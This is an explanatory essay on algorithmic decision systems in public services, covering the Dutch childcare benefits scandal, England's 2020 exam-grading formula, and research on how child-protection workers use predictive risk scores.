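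From 2013 the tax administration used a risk model to select some of the families for inspection. The model scored applications by how likely they were to be incorrect, and officials checked those with the highest scores by hand. One factor was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. NL Times reports that the model disproportionately flagged families with dual nationality. In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration 2.75 million euros for its unlawful and discriminatory use of applicants' nationality.

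The false accusations began years before the model existed, so it can't be the only cause of the scandal. In one of the best-known cases, officials investigated a childminding agency in Eindhoven after the local authorities received tips about it. They visited 16 childminders, found no evidence of fraud and still classified 317 of the agency's clients as fraudsters. In many such cases, investigators assumed that 80 per cent of a suspected group were guilty, without figures to support this. The repayment rule then did the most damage. A more accurate model would have picked out fewer innocent parents for inspection, but the administration would have treated a parent with a missing signature just as severely.

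Officials aimed these checks at parents, but the results also harmed children. In *Government acknowledges additional suffering of children placed in care* (2025), the Dutch government accepts the findings of the Hamer Commission's investigation. The repayment demands led to debt, poverty and stress, which caused or worsened family problems. Neighbourhood teams and child-protection workers then failed to recognise that money was the cause. Some children who might otherwise have stayed at home went into care. NL Times' *Children hurt in tax office benefits scandal will get compensation* (2021) reports that the government expected about 95,000 children to qualify for payments of between 2,000 and 10,000 euros.

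Counts of the children taken into care from parents wronged in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal vary by source and date. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit scandal* (2022) reported in May 2022 that Statistics Netherlands (CBS), the national statistics agency, had counted 1,675 for the years 2015 to 2021. By November, with six more months of data, the figure had risen to 2,090, and 645 of those children had still been living away from their parents in June 2022, according to NL Times' *Far more children taken from homes of victims* (2022). The following year, officials matched the records of the tax administration, the child-protection board and the courts. The Dutch government's *Targeted support offered to victims of the childcare benefits scandal* (2023) gives the first result as 1,819 children of 1,168 parents. The government expected to find more because courts do not all record their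 rulings in the same way.

None of these figures measures how many children went into care because of the scandal. Inspectie JenV (2023), the Dutch justice inspectorate, reported that affected families were on average four times as likely to have a child placed under supervision or guardianship. But the scandal disproportionately affected single parents and families from ethnic minorities, and some of them might have come to the attention of child protection anyway.

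At the inspectorate's request, CBS compared the affected families with others for *Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (2022), taking account of household type, education, income and use of care services. CBS first concluded that the scandal had not led to more child-protection measures, because similar families not affected by it faced such measures about as often. In January 2023, CBS corrected three headings in its publications on the subject, as Inspectie JenV noted in an addendum. The newspaper *Algemeen Dagblad* described the correction as the withdrawal of a disputed conclusion.

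The dispute is partly about what to hold constant. Suppose a false debt makes a family poor, and poverty makes the children more likely to be taken into care. A statistician who compares this family only with equally poor families may find no difference, because the comparison removes the effect of the poverty the debt caused. If she compares it with average families, she may blame the scandal for problems that existed before it. She would have to match families on their circumstances before the first repayment demand, which in some cases came as early as 2005.

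Inspectie JenV planned a second inquiry into why wronged families had come into contact with child protection, and examined 20 of these families in detail. Such research can trace how a debt led to a crisis in a particular home, but it can't produce a national total. Given the Hamer Commission's findings, the scandal very probably played a part in some removals, but nobody can say how many of the 2,090 children would have stayed at home without it.

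It is also doubtful that anyone could call the harm unforeseen after 2017. The National Ombudsman, who handles complaints about Dutch public bodies, criticised the treatment of parents in a report that August, and Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax administration, warned her superiors the same year. The practice continued after senior officials had been told what was happening to the parents, even if nobody had thought about the effect on their children.

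### England's school grades in 2020

England's government cancelled the summer exams in 2020 because of Covid-19. Teachers instead sent the regulator, Ofqual, the grade they thought each pupil would have achieved, and ranked the pupils in each subject from strongest to weakest. The education secretary had told Ofqual to keep the spread of grades similar to earlier years. Because teachers' predictions were generally higher than past results, Ofqual standardised them.

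For A-levels, the exams that decide university places, it began with the grades that the school's pupils had achieved in the subject over the previous three years. It then adjusted them if this year's pupils had done better or worse in their earlier exams than those before them. For each grade, the calculation was:

expected share = past share + r × (q − p)

Here *q* is the share of this year's pupils who would be expected to get the grade based on their earlier exam results, *p* is the same figure for past years' pupils, and *r* is the proportion of this year's pupils whose earlier results Ofqual could find. Suppose 10 per cent of a school's pupils usually got an A, and earlier results pointed to 12 per cent this year against 9 per cent in the past. If Ofqual had everyone's results, the school could expect 13 per cent to get an A, or about four pupils in a class of 30. The four pupils the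 teacher ranked highest would get the As, and the fifth would get a B however good her work was.

Ofqual already used pupils' earlier results to keep national standards steady from year to year, but in a normal year each pupil also sat an exam. In 2020 a statistical method for large groups determined individual grades. A brilliant pupil at a school with a poor record could lose a grade because of how other pupils had done two years before, regardless of her own written work.

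The method did not work for small classes, because the past results of three or four pupils are a poor guide to those of the next three or four. Ofqual therefore kept the teachers' grades for classes of about five or fewer, and blended them with the formula's results for classes of up to about 15. This was statistically sound, but it favoured private schools, though no one at Ofqual had set out to do so, because the teachers' grades were more generous and small classes are more common in private schools. The share of A-levels at grade A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points in private schools compared with 2019, by 2 points in comprehensives and by only 0.3 points in sixth-form and further-education colleges, where classes tend to be large.

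The House of Commons Education Committee warned in July 2020 that the grading arrangements could disadvantage particular groups of pupils. When the results came out on 13 August, the model had lowered about 39 per cent of teachers' grades, nearly all of them by one grade, and raised about 2 per cent. Pupils protested in the streets. Scotland had already gone back to teachers' grades on 11 August, and on 17 August Ofqual and the government gave way and let each pupil in England keep the teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher.

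The Dutch parents had waited years for a similar reversal. They had received their letters one at a time and many believed they were alone, whereas the English pupils all got their results on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers expected.

The reversal had unintended effects too. About 38 per cent of A-level entries received an A or above, up from 25 per cent in 2019, and some university courses had more qualified applicants than places. Pupils whose teachers had predicted cautiously, as Ofqual had asked, were competing with pupils whose teachers had been generous.

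## Who understands the effects, and who does not

People can know exactly how a system reaches its result without knowing what the result does to anyone's life. Ofqual's grading formula fits on one line, but the public learned how much it favoured private schools only when the results came out. Someone can learn from a system's rulebook which facts go in, how much each one counts and where the cut-offs lie, but not, for example, whether a woman on 14 hours of care a week still eats properly.

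If Mrs Dunn's county printed its whole points table on the back of her letter, she could check that 27 points means 14 hours of care. But neither she nor the county could learn from the table how many applicants get less care than they did last year, or how many of those have nobody else to help them.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024), a study of algorithms that people campaigned against, describes how Missouri published a planned rule for deciding who qualifies for home care and invited comments. To estimate the rule's effects, legal aid organisations and outside researchers worked with home-care nurses, who filled in assessments for 1,200 patients. The researchers found that a large group of residents would face severe cuts, and that the rule contained logical errors. Publishing the rule made this work possible, but somebody still had to apply it to real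 patients to estimate its effects.

People can also understand a system's effects without knowing how it works. A county might learn from follow-up visits that its falls programme prevents injuries, even if no one can say why the model picked particular people. Officials mostly need to know the effects when they decide whether to keep a system, but someone who wants to appeal a decision mostly needs to know how the system reached it.

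### Three sources of opacity

*How the machine ‘thinks’* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity in algorithms that classify and rank people. First, a company or government may keep its method secret. Jordan's government, for example, ranks families for cash assistance using 57 factors and has declined to publish them, according to Johnson and colleagues. Second, even when the method is public, most people lack the technical skill to read it. Third, some machine-learning models are so large and complex that even skilled readers can't follow them. *Burrell, J. (2016) ‘How the machine “thinks”’* (2026), a blog summary of the article, explains that even transparent code may not give reasons a human can understand.

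Each form needs a different remedy. In Idaho, a class action forced the state to reveal how it set care budgets for people with disabilities, which ended the secrecy. The lawyers then had to pay experts to explain what the state had disclosed. According to Johnson and colleagues, the case required more than 40,000 dollars in expert fees and 2,000 hours of lawyers' time. If the model had been too complex for anyone to understand, a court order and expert help would not have been enough.

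Burrell's categories are all about how a system works. Mrs Dunn's county could publish its points table, explain it in plain language and avoid machine learning, and still not know whether people manage on the hours they get.

### What each party can see

Designers usually know the mechanism best, especially if they wrote the rules themselves. They know about its effects mainly from the records they started with and, for a predictive model, from comparing its predictions with later records. That comparison shows whether the recorded event happened, but not what became of a family after an official acted on the score. Designers may also have little financial reason to find out. When courts ruled against the way Arkansas had introduced its home-care algorithm, the state had to pay the entire settlement, and interRAI, the algorithm's developer, did not have to contribute.

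The agency is best placed to learn the effects, because it knows whose care changed and when. Calling 100 people three months after a change in their hours, at 20 minutes a call, would take one employee about a week. But if senior officials watch mainly spending and waiting times, they will see a harmful cut in care as progress. An agency can also fail to understand its own decision system. Johnson and colleagues report that when one Arkansas resident wrote to complain about losing hours of care, no one in the state could explain the reduction.

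Front-line workers often understand the effects of a decision better than they understand how the algorithm weighs their answers. The nurse in Mrs Dunn's kitchen can see that there is no food in the fridge, even if she does not know how many points her ticks are worth. Wisconsin's caseworkers understood that a foster family short of money might give up a child. Some organisations adopt algorithms partly to keep such knowledge out of the decision. Johnson and colleagues found owners who thought that nurse assessors or letting agents had "too much empathy" to cut hours or raise rents.

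Mrs Dunn will know within a week whether she can manage. She knows better than anyone how the decision affects her, but she may not realise that software had any part in it. This lack of awareness seems to keep harmful systems in use longer. In the cases that Johnson and colleagues studied, consumer products such as chatbots were abandoned sooner than systems that governments and other organisations applied to people who might not know about them. Mrs Dunn also can't tell whether her neighbours received the same letter, so somebody would have to combine her experience with theirs to learn much about the rule.

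### What lay people expect of the software

People also bring their own beliefs about software to a decision, whether they are reading a letter from the county or reviewing a case. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 777 adults in the United States. They randomly assigned each participant a hypothetical decision about a health insurance premium, a job application, a prison sentence or a mortgage. Participants rated how acceptable it would be for a human and for an automated system to make the decision, and explained their answers in their own words. They then chose between systems with different flaws.

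| Scenario | Found a human decision acceptable | Found an automated decision acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Job application | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| Mortgage | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Health insurance | 49% | 48% |
| Prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% |

Participants preferred human decisions in every scenario except insurance, where the difference was not statistically significant. They valued a human's ability to look beyond the numbers and consider how someone's life had changed. When they had to choose between a fairer system and a more accurate one, 68 to 80 per cent, depending on the scenario, chose accuracy and accepted some bias. The study's example of bias was a system that favours brunettes, which may be easier to accept than one that favours one race.

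In written answers, some participants also said that automated systems handle large-scale data without error, though these answers do not show how common the belief is. Others worried that wrong information could enter a system unnoticed. A case manager in Mrs Dunn's county who thinks that software makes no mistakes with data has little reason to compare the 14 hours on her screen with the nurse's notes. Bosri and colleagues warn that human oversight can itself be risky when the overseers have a limited understanding of what they are assessing.

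None of the scenarios involved child protection or care, and 12 per cent of the participants worked in machine learning, a far higher share than in the general population. The reported age groups stop at 65 and include everyone except the 4 per cent who gave no age. So we can learn very little from the survey about what people of Mrs Dunn's age think.

*A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reports on five workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States in late 2019. Participants saw AI as a rigid rule-follower that was good at mechanical tasks and bad at moral judgements. Several wanted explanations because they could not appeal without one. Another said she might not understand the explanation anyway, and preferred the most accurate system as long as she could appeal and discuss the result with someone. An explanation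 could help Mrs Dunn notice that the nurse had ticked the wrong box, but it wouldn't show her whether the boxes were the right ones.

### Is the gap wider for children and older people?

Institutions probably know even less about how their decisions affect children and older people than about how they affect other people. This is because the effects depend on circumstances at home that the data omit, and because the data include few of the youngest and oldest people. Complaints from these groups, which might reveal a problem, also arrive late or not at all.

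Suppose two women each score 27 points and get 14 hours of care. One has a daughter next door who cooks for her, and the other sees nobody between Friday and Monday. If the county records only the points and the hours, no analysis of its records can show which woman is coping.

Missing circumstances affect adults of working age too. For example, a refused loan does less harm to someone with rich parents, and the bank may not ask about them. But a person who can't wash or feed herself depends more directly on who is at home, so the omission is more serious for young children, many older people and disabled adults like Daniel. The county could add a question about family help, but if having a helpful daughter reduced a woman's hours, applicants would soon learn not to mention such help.

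*Ageism in artificial intelligence for health*, a 2022 policy brief from the World Health Organization, reports that the data sets used to train medical AI models often exclude older people, even though they are probably the largest group of health-care users in many countries. Clinical trials tend to include too few older people, and many older people use digital technology less and so leave less data behind. The data that do exist may not be broken down finely enough to show how much older people differ from one another. A model trained mostly on younger patients may then misdiagnose an older one.

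An average can also hide a model's poor accuracy for a small group. If a model makes correct predictions for 90 per cent of 9,900 residents but for only 60 per cent of another 100, all over the age of 90, its overall accuracy is 89.7 per cent. An official who sees only that figure will notice nothing wrong. Checking the oldest group separately would help, but 100 people don't provide much evidence. If 20 of them fell in a year, the underlying rate for people like them could plausibly be from about 12 to 28 per cent.

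WHO's concern applies only partly to the decisions of public bodies, because a county's home-care files cover many people in their eighties and a child-protection agency's files cover many children. The gaps in these files are narrower. A newborn has almost no history, so a model has to rely mainly on information about her parents, and a 97-year-old with a rare illness will have few counterparts even in a large county. Thin data are therefore a good reason to distrust a general medical model used on older patients, but a weaker reason to distrust a formula that a county built for older people.

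A baby can't complain, and an older person may die before anyone investigates. One case in *The Fall of an Algorithm* is a lawsuit that the families of dead patients brought over an insurer's algorithm for deciding how long to pay for care after a hospital stay.

Age is only part of the explanation. The Dutch parents were adults and still waited years for the kind of reversal that England's pupils won in four days. Mrs Dunn's situation is closer to the parents', because her letter arrives on its own and she has nothing to compare it with.

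An institution that relies on complaints to find errors can wrongly conclude that few complaints mean few errors. If a system makes 100 wrong decisions about working-age adults and 100 about isolated older people, and 20 people in the first group complain but only two in the second, it will look ten times safer for the older group. Of the three reasons, this one is the most convincing for young children and isolated older people. It is also relatively easy to act on, because the institution can check a random sample of cases without waiting for complaints.

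### How faults come to light

Johnson and colleagues gathered their cases from research articles, web searches, three databases of AI incidents, and conversations with academics and campaigners. They also searched specifically for cases outside the United States and Europe, which dominated their first collection. They looked for harmful algorithms that organisations had abandoned or that critics had called on them to abandon, and selected 40 with enough public documentation to build a timeline. Organisations had abandoned 24 of these by the time of the study.

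Sixteen of the 40 systems dealt with child welfare, social services, benefits or health. Going by the paper's case list and text, the main challenge came through lawsuits in four cases, through journalists (sometimes alongside researchers) in three and through a petition in one. In seven others, outside researchers, auditors or human rights groups examined the system and reported problems. A government's own pre-launch checks stopped a system only in New Zealand, where a minister halted a tool for predicting risks to children after research during the ethics approval process raised major concerns. Testing thus exposed problems in eight cases, as many as lawsuits, journalists and petitions combined, but outsiders did the testing in seven of them.

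This count doesn't measure how often agencies catch their own mistakes. The researchers looked for public campaigns, and a fault that an official quietly fixes during a trial is unlikely to reach an incident database.

In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) looked for automated systems that government bodies had paused or cancelled. They found 61 in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, and recorded every factor that seemed to have influenced each decision. Doubts within government about whether the system worked played a part in 31 cases, more than any other factor. Criticism or protest by civil society played a part in 26, critical media investigations in 24 and legal action in 19.

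Agencies do notice failures, but often after the system has begun to affect people. Eighteen of the 61 cases were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance. Of the other 43, agencies stopped three systems during development, nine after a pilot and 31 after putting them into use. Officials were more likely to act on doubts about whether a system did its job than on doubts about its effects on people's rights. Government concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination played a part in only 13 cases.

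Ending a system does not necessarily repair the harm it caused. Johnson and colleagues found that most organisations that abandoned an algorithm after using it left its past decisions in place. They knew of no agency that had reopened child-welfare investigations it had closed with an algorithm's help. Pupils in England were unusual in getting new grades after the grading algorithm was abandoned.

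### The comparison with human judgement

Human decisions can be even harder to inspect. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2018) argues that discrimination is very hard to prove when people make the decisions, because human decisions are ambiguous. People can hide their reasons, and may not know them. A case manager who gives Mrs Dunn 14 hours may sincerely say that the file supports it, when she is always stricter with people who seem well spoken. Some participants surveyed by Bosri and colleagues worried that an employee's mood on the day could change the result.

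An investigator can test an algorithm in ways that would be impossible with a person, by changing one fact and running the case again with everything else the same. If she changes Mrs Dunn's bathing answer to "full help", Mrs Dunn's hours of care double. She can repeat this for every applicant and count how many would get twice as much care if one answer changed. Asking a case manager to decide 1,000 cases again would not work nearly as well, because she might remember some of them, grow tired or decide more carefully when watched.

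The investigator can also examine what the designers asked a model to predict, which records they trained it on and which information they left out. The third of Burrell's forms of opacity is less of an obstacle here than it first appears, because the investigator can compare results for different inputs without following every calculation. Kleinberg and his co-authors accept that none of this happens automatically. The law has to require organisations to keep the necessary records and let investigators use them.

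Their argument about the mechanism is right whenever those conditions hold. Effects are also easier to predict under a fixed rule, because people can test it on thousands of cases before it takes effect, as the Missouri coalition did on a smaller scale. No one could have forecast the decisions of several hundred nurses so precisely. But those conditions often don't hold. Johnson and colleagues found that outside auditors could not freely test systems that only an agency's own staff could operate, such as those used by social workers, and often had no realistic data to test them with. Jordan's 57 factors are secret, so people outside its government can inspect them no more easily than an official's private thoughts.

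The argument is weaker on what happens after the decision. Rerunning the formula won't show whether Mrs Dunn is eating, but a nurse who visits her again in the spring can see that and may be able to change the care plan the same afternoon. The nurse's advantage over the software comes from the visit, so a case manager who never visits doesn't have it.

Human inconsistency can also give people a second chance. A German participant in the workshops held by Woodruff and colleagues pointed out that someone rejected by one institution can try another, which may apply different criteria, but that if all the institutions use the same system, the answer will be the same everywhere. An investigator can find an error more easily when an algorithm repeats it, but an applicant then has a harder time escaping it. Mrs Dunn can apply to only one county, so an investigator would help her more than a choice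 of institutions would.

Many systems combine software with human judgement, which makes them harder to inspect than software alone. An investigator can rerun the formula that produced 14 hours. But if a case manager then changes the number to 20, or keeps it at 14, the investigator has to rely on whatever reasons the case manager wrote down.

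## Risk scores in child protection

American child-protection hotlines are among the few places where researchers have watched people make decisions with a risk score in front of them. Agencies receive about four million calls a year about suspected abuse or neglect, concerning roughly a tenth of the country's children. Grimon and Mills (2025) explain in *Better Together?* that staff have a few minutes to choose which families to investigate and can't visit them all. Using Californian records from 2014 to 2019, the two economists calculated that most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated.

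Many agencies hope that a statistical model will help them miss fewer of these children. According to Saxena and Guha, the American Civil Liberties Union found in 2021 that 26 states had considered using predictive models in child welfare. The best-known model is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced in August 2016.

### From a telephone call to a score

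Suppose a teacher calls the county's hotline about Leo, a seven-year-old who often comes to school hungry and whose mother smelled of alcohol at the school gate. A call screener writes down the allegation, asks the teacher what else she knows, looks up the family in the county's databases and runs the tool.

If the teacher had reported sexual abuse or a bodily injury, the county would have had to investigate regardless of the score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that rules of this kind covered about 19 per cent of the scored referrals it examined. The score can affect only the remaining cases, where staff can choose whether to investigate.

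The developers trained the original version on referrals from April 2010 to July 2014. It drew on records about everyone connected with a referral, including their age, earlier contact with child welfare, public benefits, criminal history, and treatment for addiction or mental illness. One model estimated the chance that officials would place the child outside the home, and a second estimated the chance of another hotline call about the child.

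The tool turned each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 by dividing referrals into 20 equal groups, so a score of 20 put a child in roughly the top 5 per cent. The screener saw only the highest score that either model gave to any child on the referral. Leo's file could therefore show his teenage half-sister's score of 19.

If any child's placement score was 18 or higher, the screen showed the label "mandatory screen-in". Staff could still decide not to investigate, but they needed a supervisor's approval. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, describe the process some years later. The call screener makes a recommendation and a supervisor makes the final decision in every case. If staff choose not to investigate a family with a score of 18 or more, they must also write down their reasons, a step the designers added to make people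 stop and think. The caseworker who visits the family does not see the score.

Leo's supervisor thus has the authority to settle his case, but disagreeing with a score of 19 takes more work than accepting it, because she has to explain any disagreement in writing.

In 2018 the county removed public benefits records from the tool's inputs and, at the staff's request, added broad categories of allegation such as "Caregiver Substance Abuse". The model now uses some of what the teacher said, but it can't distinguish a mother who had a glass of wine at lunch from one who was too drunk to walk home.

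A high score means that children with records like Leo's often ended up in foster care, not that someone is likely to hurt him. Developers use foster care placement as a proxy because it is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's own files. But the agency itself decides which children to remove, and one call screener told Kawakami and colleagues that the agency's involvement with a family inevitably raises the risk of removal.

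### When the score on the screen was wrong

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a technical fault had distorted some of the scores. Database queries had returned zeros for events that had happened. Most of the displayed scores were right or close to it, but some were more than 12 points too low.

It would be unethical to give hotline staff false scores as an experiment, so the fault was a rare chance to see how staff would respond to them. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores that staff should have seen and compared them with the decisions in 11,802 referrals.

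The tool influenced which referrals staff investigated, although the overall share they investigated was about 45 per cent both before and after its launch. Among cases whose recalculated score was above the threshold, staff investigated 58 per cent before the launch and 71 per cent after it.

However, they did not always follow it. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases that carried the mandatory label, and 57 per cent of those that carried it only because of the fault. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases displayed with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 per cent of the others.

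Investigators' later findings suggest that these were good choices. Among the families they visited with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score had been too low, and for 15 per cent of the others.

Staff may never have noticed the tool's errors. They had heard the call, and the databases they consulted still held the correct records. Someone who had just read about three earlier investigations would worry about the child even if the tool had counted none. This protection is useful, but it depends on staff reading the records for themselves.

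It also depends on staff knowing how to read them. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these staff had learned to make decisions without a score, and ask whether people hired later would do as well. When Kawakami and colleagues visited the office, four of the nine call screeners they interviewed had never done the job without the tool.

Families whose scores were too high received less protection. Staff corrected for these errors only in the highest range, and even there they investigated more than half of the families wrongly given the mandatory label. Some of those families would have received a visit anyway, but the fault made a visit harder to avoid.

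### Racial gaps in the advice and in the decisions

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) asked how the tool's advice and the staff's decisions differed for Black and white children. They compared what staff did between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child the tool rated high risk and no one else.

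In April 2022 the county told the researchers that their data contained errors, such as faulty identifiers for children, and sent them a new set. In an *Extended Analysis* of the paper, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated all the calculations for 35,697 children. The corrected figures cover only referrals in which staff had a choice.

| Share of children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
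|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Tool's advice followed in every case | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The gap between Black and white children's investigation rates was much smaller when staff made decisions with the tool than it would have been if the tool had decided alone. This is partly because more children would have been investigated under the tool alone, which leaves more room for a gap. But the relative difference was also smaller under the staff. Black children were 16 per cent more likely than white children to be investigated, compared with 36 per cent under the tool alone.

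In these figures, the gap in the staff's decisions hardly changed after 2016, although the original paper's title could suggest that the county became fairer. The staff's main achievement was to keep the tool's larger gap out of their decisions.

The workers may not have been trying to reduce racial disparities. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary of the research for general readers, describes a worker who checked the parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. The worker considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant to the child's current situation. If such old records are more common among Black parents, ignoring them will narrow the racial gap even when the worker never thinks about race.

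Cheng and colleagues first calculated that the tool alone would be right for 51.0 per cent of children and staff for 46.5 per cent. With the corrected data, the figures were 48.4 per cent for the tool and 50.4 per cent for staff, and the researchers withdrew any claim about which was more accurate. The comparison was hard to interpret in any case, because an investigation can itself lead to the removal that the tool is meant to predict.

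Rittenhouse (2026) studied the same tool's introduction and reached a more favourable conclusion, that it reduced the gaps between Black and white children in both screening decisions and removals from home. An analysis of false alarms and missed cases suggested that children of both races were better off. De-Arteaga and colleagues had also found a slight fall in investigations of Black children and a slight rise for white children. The studies' findings differ on whether the county's decisions became more equal, but none found that staff using the tool widened the gap.

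### Pressure to agree

Figures like these can't show why a supervisor accepted a score. Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37 hours at the Allegheny office, watching staff work and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors, who had used the tool for up to five years.

Staff explained many of their overrides by citing facts the model did not have. One family's high score seemed to come from the father's record, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. Some scores had risen because separated parents kept reporting each other. In another case, staff investigated despite a low score because the caller had described a worrying relative who was visiting the family.

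But several staff felt they could not disagree too often. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the mandatory label. No one had named an acceptable rate, but one supervisor believed that "someone's watching". Some staff admitted going along with a high score against their own judgement. Others thought writing the required explanation was a waste of time, since they rarely got a useful answer and sometimes got a lecture on why the score was right.

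People may also underestimate how much a score affects them. One call screener said the score had never changed their recommendations. The researchers then watched the same person switch from recommending no investigation to recommending one because the score was high, even though it was below the mandatory threshold.

Most of the staff knew little about how the tool worked. The county publishes a lot about it, but told its own staff less to keep them from adjusting their answers to get the score they wanted. The worry was reasonable, because caseworkers in Wisconsin did this with the assessment that set foster parents' pay. The secrecy does not seem to have worked very well. Allegheny's staff bet on what a score would be, and sometimes left a relative out of the calculation and ran it again to see what changed. They worked out that earlier referrals raised the score, but wrongly believed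 that having more children in a family did too.

One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the data and could not tell whether this was a fault. Someone who doesn't know what goes into a score will struggle to decide whether new information is a reason to doubt it or is already included in it.

Staff thought they had become less likely to disagree with the tool over the years, partly because they had given up on improving it. This weakens the assumption that the override rates of 2016 and 2017 would last, but the accounts of thirteen people in one office can't show how often staff gave in to pressure.

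### Two randomised trials

A randomised trial can show whether access to a score changes what happens to children. Grimon and Mills ran one covering 4,681 children in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022, with a similar tool from the same group of developers. Software randomly assigned each household to have its score shown or hidden, and the household kept that assignment if somebody reported the family again.

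Teams of about five social workers met every weekday morning. They read out the allegation, checked the score if they could see one, and talked until they all agreed on what to do. They could ignore the score, but their notes show that they consulted it in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available.

This tool estimates the chance that the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. It uses no information about the current allegation. The chance of removal is below 0.5 per cent for a child who scores 1, 14 per cent for a score of 15 and 48 per cent for a score of 20. When one child whom officials later removed is compared with one whom they did not, the tool gives the removed child the higher estimate about 76 per cent of the time.

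The researchers measured the results with statewide hospital records. The child-protection agency doesn't produce these records, so using them avoids much of the circularity of judging a tool by the agency's own later decisions. In the February 2026 version of the paper, children whose teams could see the score had 21 per cent fewer injury-related hospital admissions than the other children.

The researchers' preferred measure combines injuries with five other kinds of hospital visit that can be signs of maltreatment, such as visits for drug exposure or for asthma attacks that proper care might have prevented. This index fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a small average change (p = 0.046). If the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large in about one trial in 22.

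Grimon and Mills chose the six measures in advance, but not the method of combining them. Several of the separate measures became statistically significant only in an unplanned analysis limited to children referred in the first year. The largest effect, a 60 per cent drop in the number of children in the worst 1 per cent on the index, also came from an unplanned analysis. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly 14 children instead of 34. A difference of 20 badly harmed children matters a great deal, but it is a small number on which to base a national policy.

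The trial is still the best evidence that a score can help children. The score seems to have helped teams choose better among the families they discussed. Teams with the score visited more children who later turned up in hospital records with signs of harm, and fewer who were doing well. Surprisingly, they did not investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores.

Grimon and Mills suspect that the score saved teams from piecing together a long history and left them more time to consider what had changed. The teams' notes support this, because teams with the score wrote more about family structure and recent events. The benefits were also greatest in complicated cases.

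Legal and practical obstacles ruled out a third group in which the tool decided alone, so the researchers estimated how it would have done. They concluded that people using the tool would probably prevent more harm and treat groups more equally than the tool alone. They also found that teams with the score investigated fewer Black children with low scores, but only about 170 of the children in the trial were Black. The trial is part of a research programme co-led by Rhema Vaithianathan, whose group built the tool. The researchers registered the trial publicly in advance, which limits how much anyone's hopes for the tool could affect the results.

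*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second trial, with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw the scores did respond to high ones, placing more of the highest-risk children in foster care and providing more services. Lower-risk cases changed little. The children later had fewer new reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that racial gaps had widened.

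The later reports are a less convincing measure than hospital visits. A child who has moved to a foster home may have fewer reports because she is safer, or because the people who used to report her family no longer see her there. For parents, a foster placement is also one of the most serious consequences of a score, so an increase in placements needs stronger proof of benefit than an increase in home visits.

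### Why a score can matter even when staff seldom follow it

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of team discussions about 207 referrals in Douglas, another Colorado county. Some of the referrals had been randomly assigned to teams that had a risk score. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, which makes the first trial's results look puzzling.

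None of the caseworkers ever questioned a score that supported their decision. They saw little use in middling scores, such as an 8 or a 12, because these didn't help them choose between investigating and not investigating. One called such scores "useless". Allegheny's supervisors had the same complaint about scores between 10 and 14.

The team spent the longest time discussing scores that contradicted its own view, but these discussions were usually about what was wrong with the tool. Caseworkers said that it gave too much weight to old history or to alcohol, or that it didn't take into account that a family already had a social worker. They did not investigate some families with a score of 19. In one of these cases, a child had reportedly gone short of food and soap, and a caseworker argued that he wasn't malnourished and did get soap, though in small pieces.

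Some of these criticisms were correct, since the tool did ignore the current report. But the caseworkers had no technical training in the tool, and they sometimes blamed it for using information it did not have, such as parents' criminal records. They examined how the tool reached a score only when the score differed from their own judgment, so they were unlikely to discover cases where both were wrong in the same way.

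In one of the two cases that changed, the team had decided not to investigate a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. A score of 16 prompted one caseworker to reconsider the child's cuts, which may or may not have been scratches. In the other case, a score of 20 led the team to tell colleagues already working with the child about a new allegation of sexual abuse.

The timing of the score may explain part of the difference between the counties. Douglas County told its teams to discuss the case and reach a view before opening the score. In Grimon and Mills's trial, the team saw the score before the main discussion. People who have already made up their minds tend to look for reasons to dismiss a score that conflicts with their view, while people who are still undecided can take it as a reason to reread the file. No randomised trial has yet compared the two approaches, and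 the Douglas recordings come from the first months of a new tool.

If a score improves the decision in two or three cases out of 100, someone who reads 207 transcripts, only some of which involved a score, will see hardly any effect. A trial with thousands of children may still detect a reduction in injuries.

The people in these studies were useful mainly because they had information that the model lacked, such as the caller's story and who lived in the house. This makes a human final decision useful in child protection, but the result will not carry over to a reviewer who sees only the score and the data behind it. The way the work is organised also matters. The Colorado teams had to agree among themselves and faced no penalty for ignoring the score, while Allegheny's supervisors thought that someone was counting their overrides.

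None of this research measured how a needless investigation affects a family. Hospital records can show that a child broke an arm, but not that she was afraid for months that investigators would come back and take her away.

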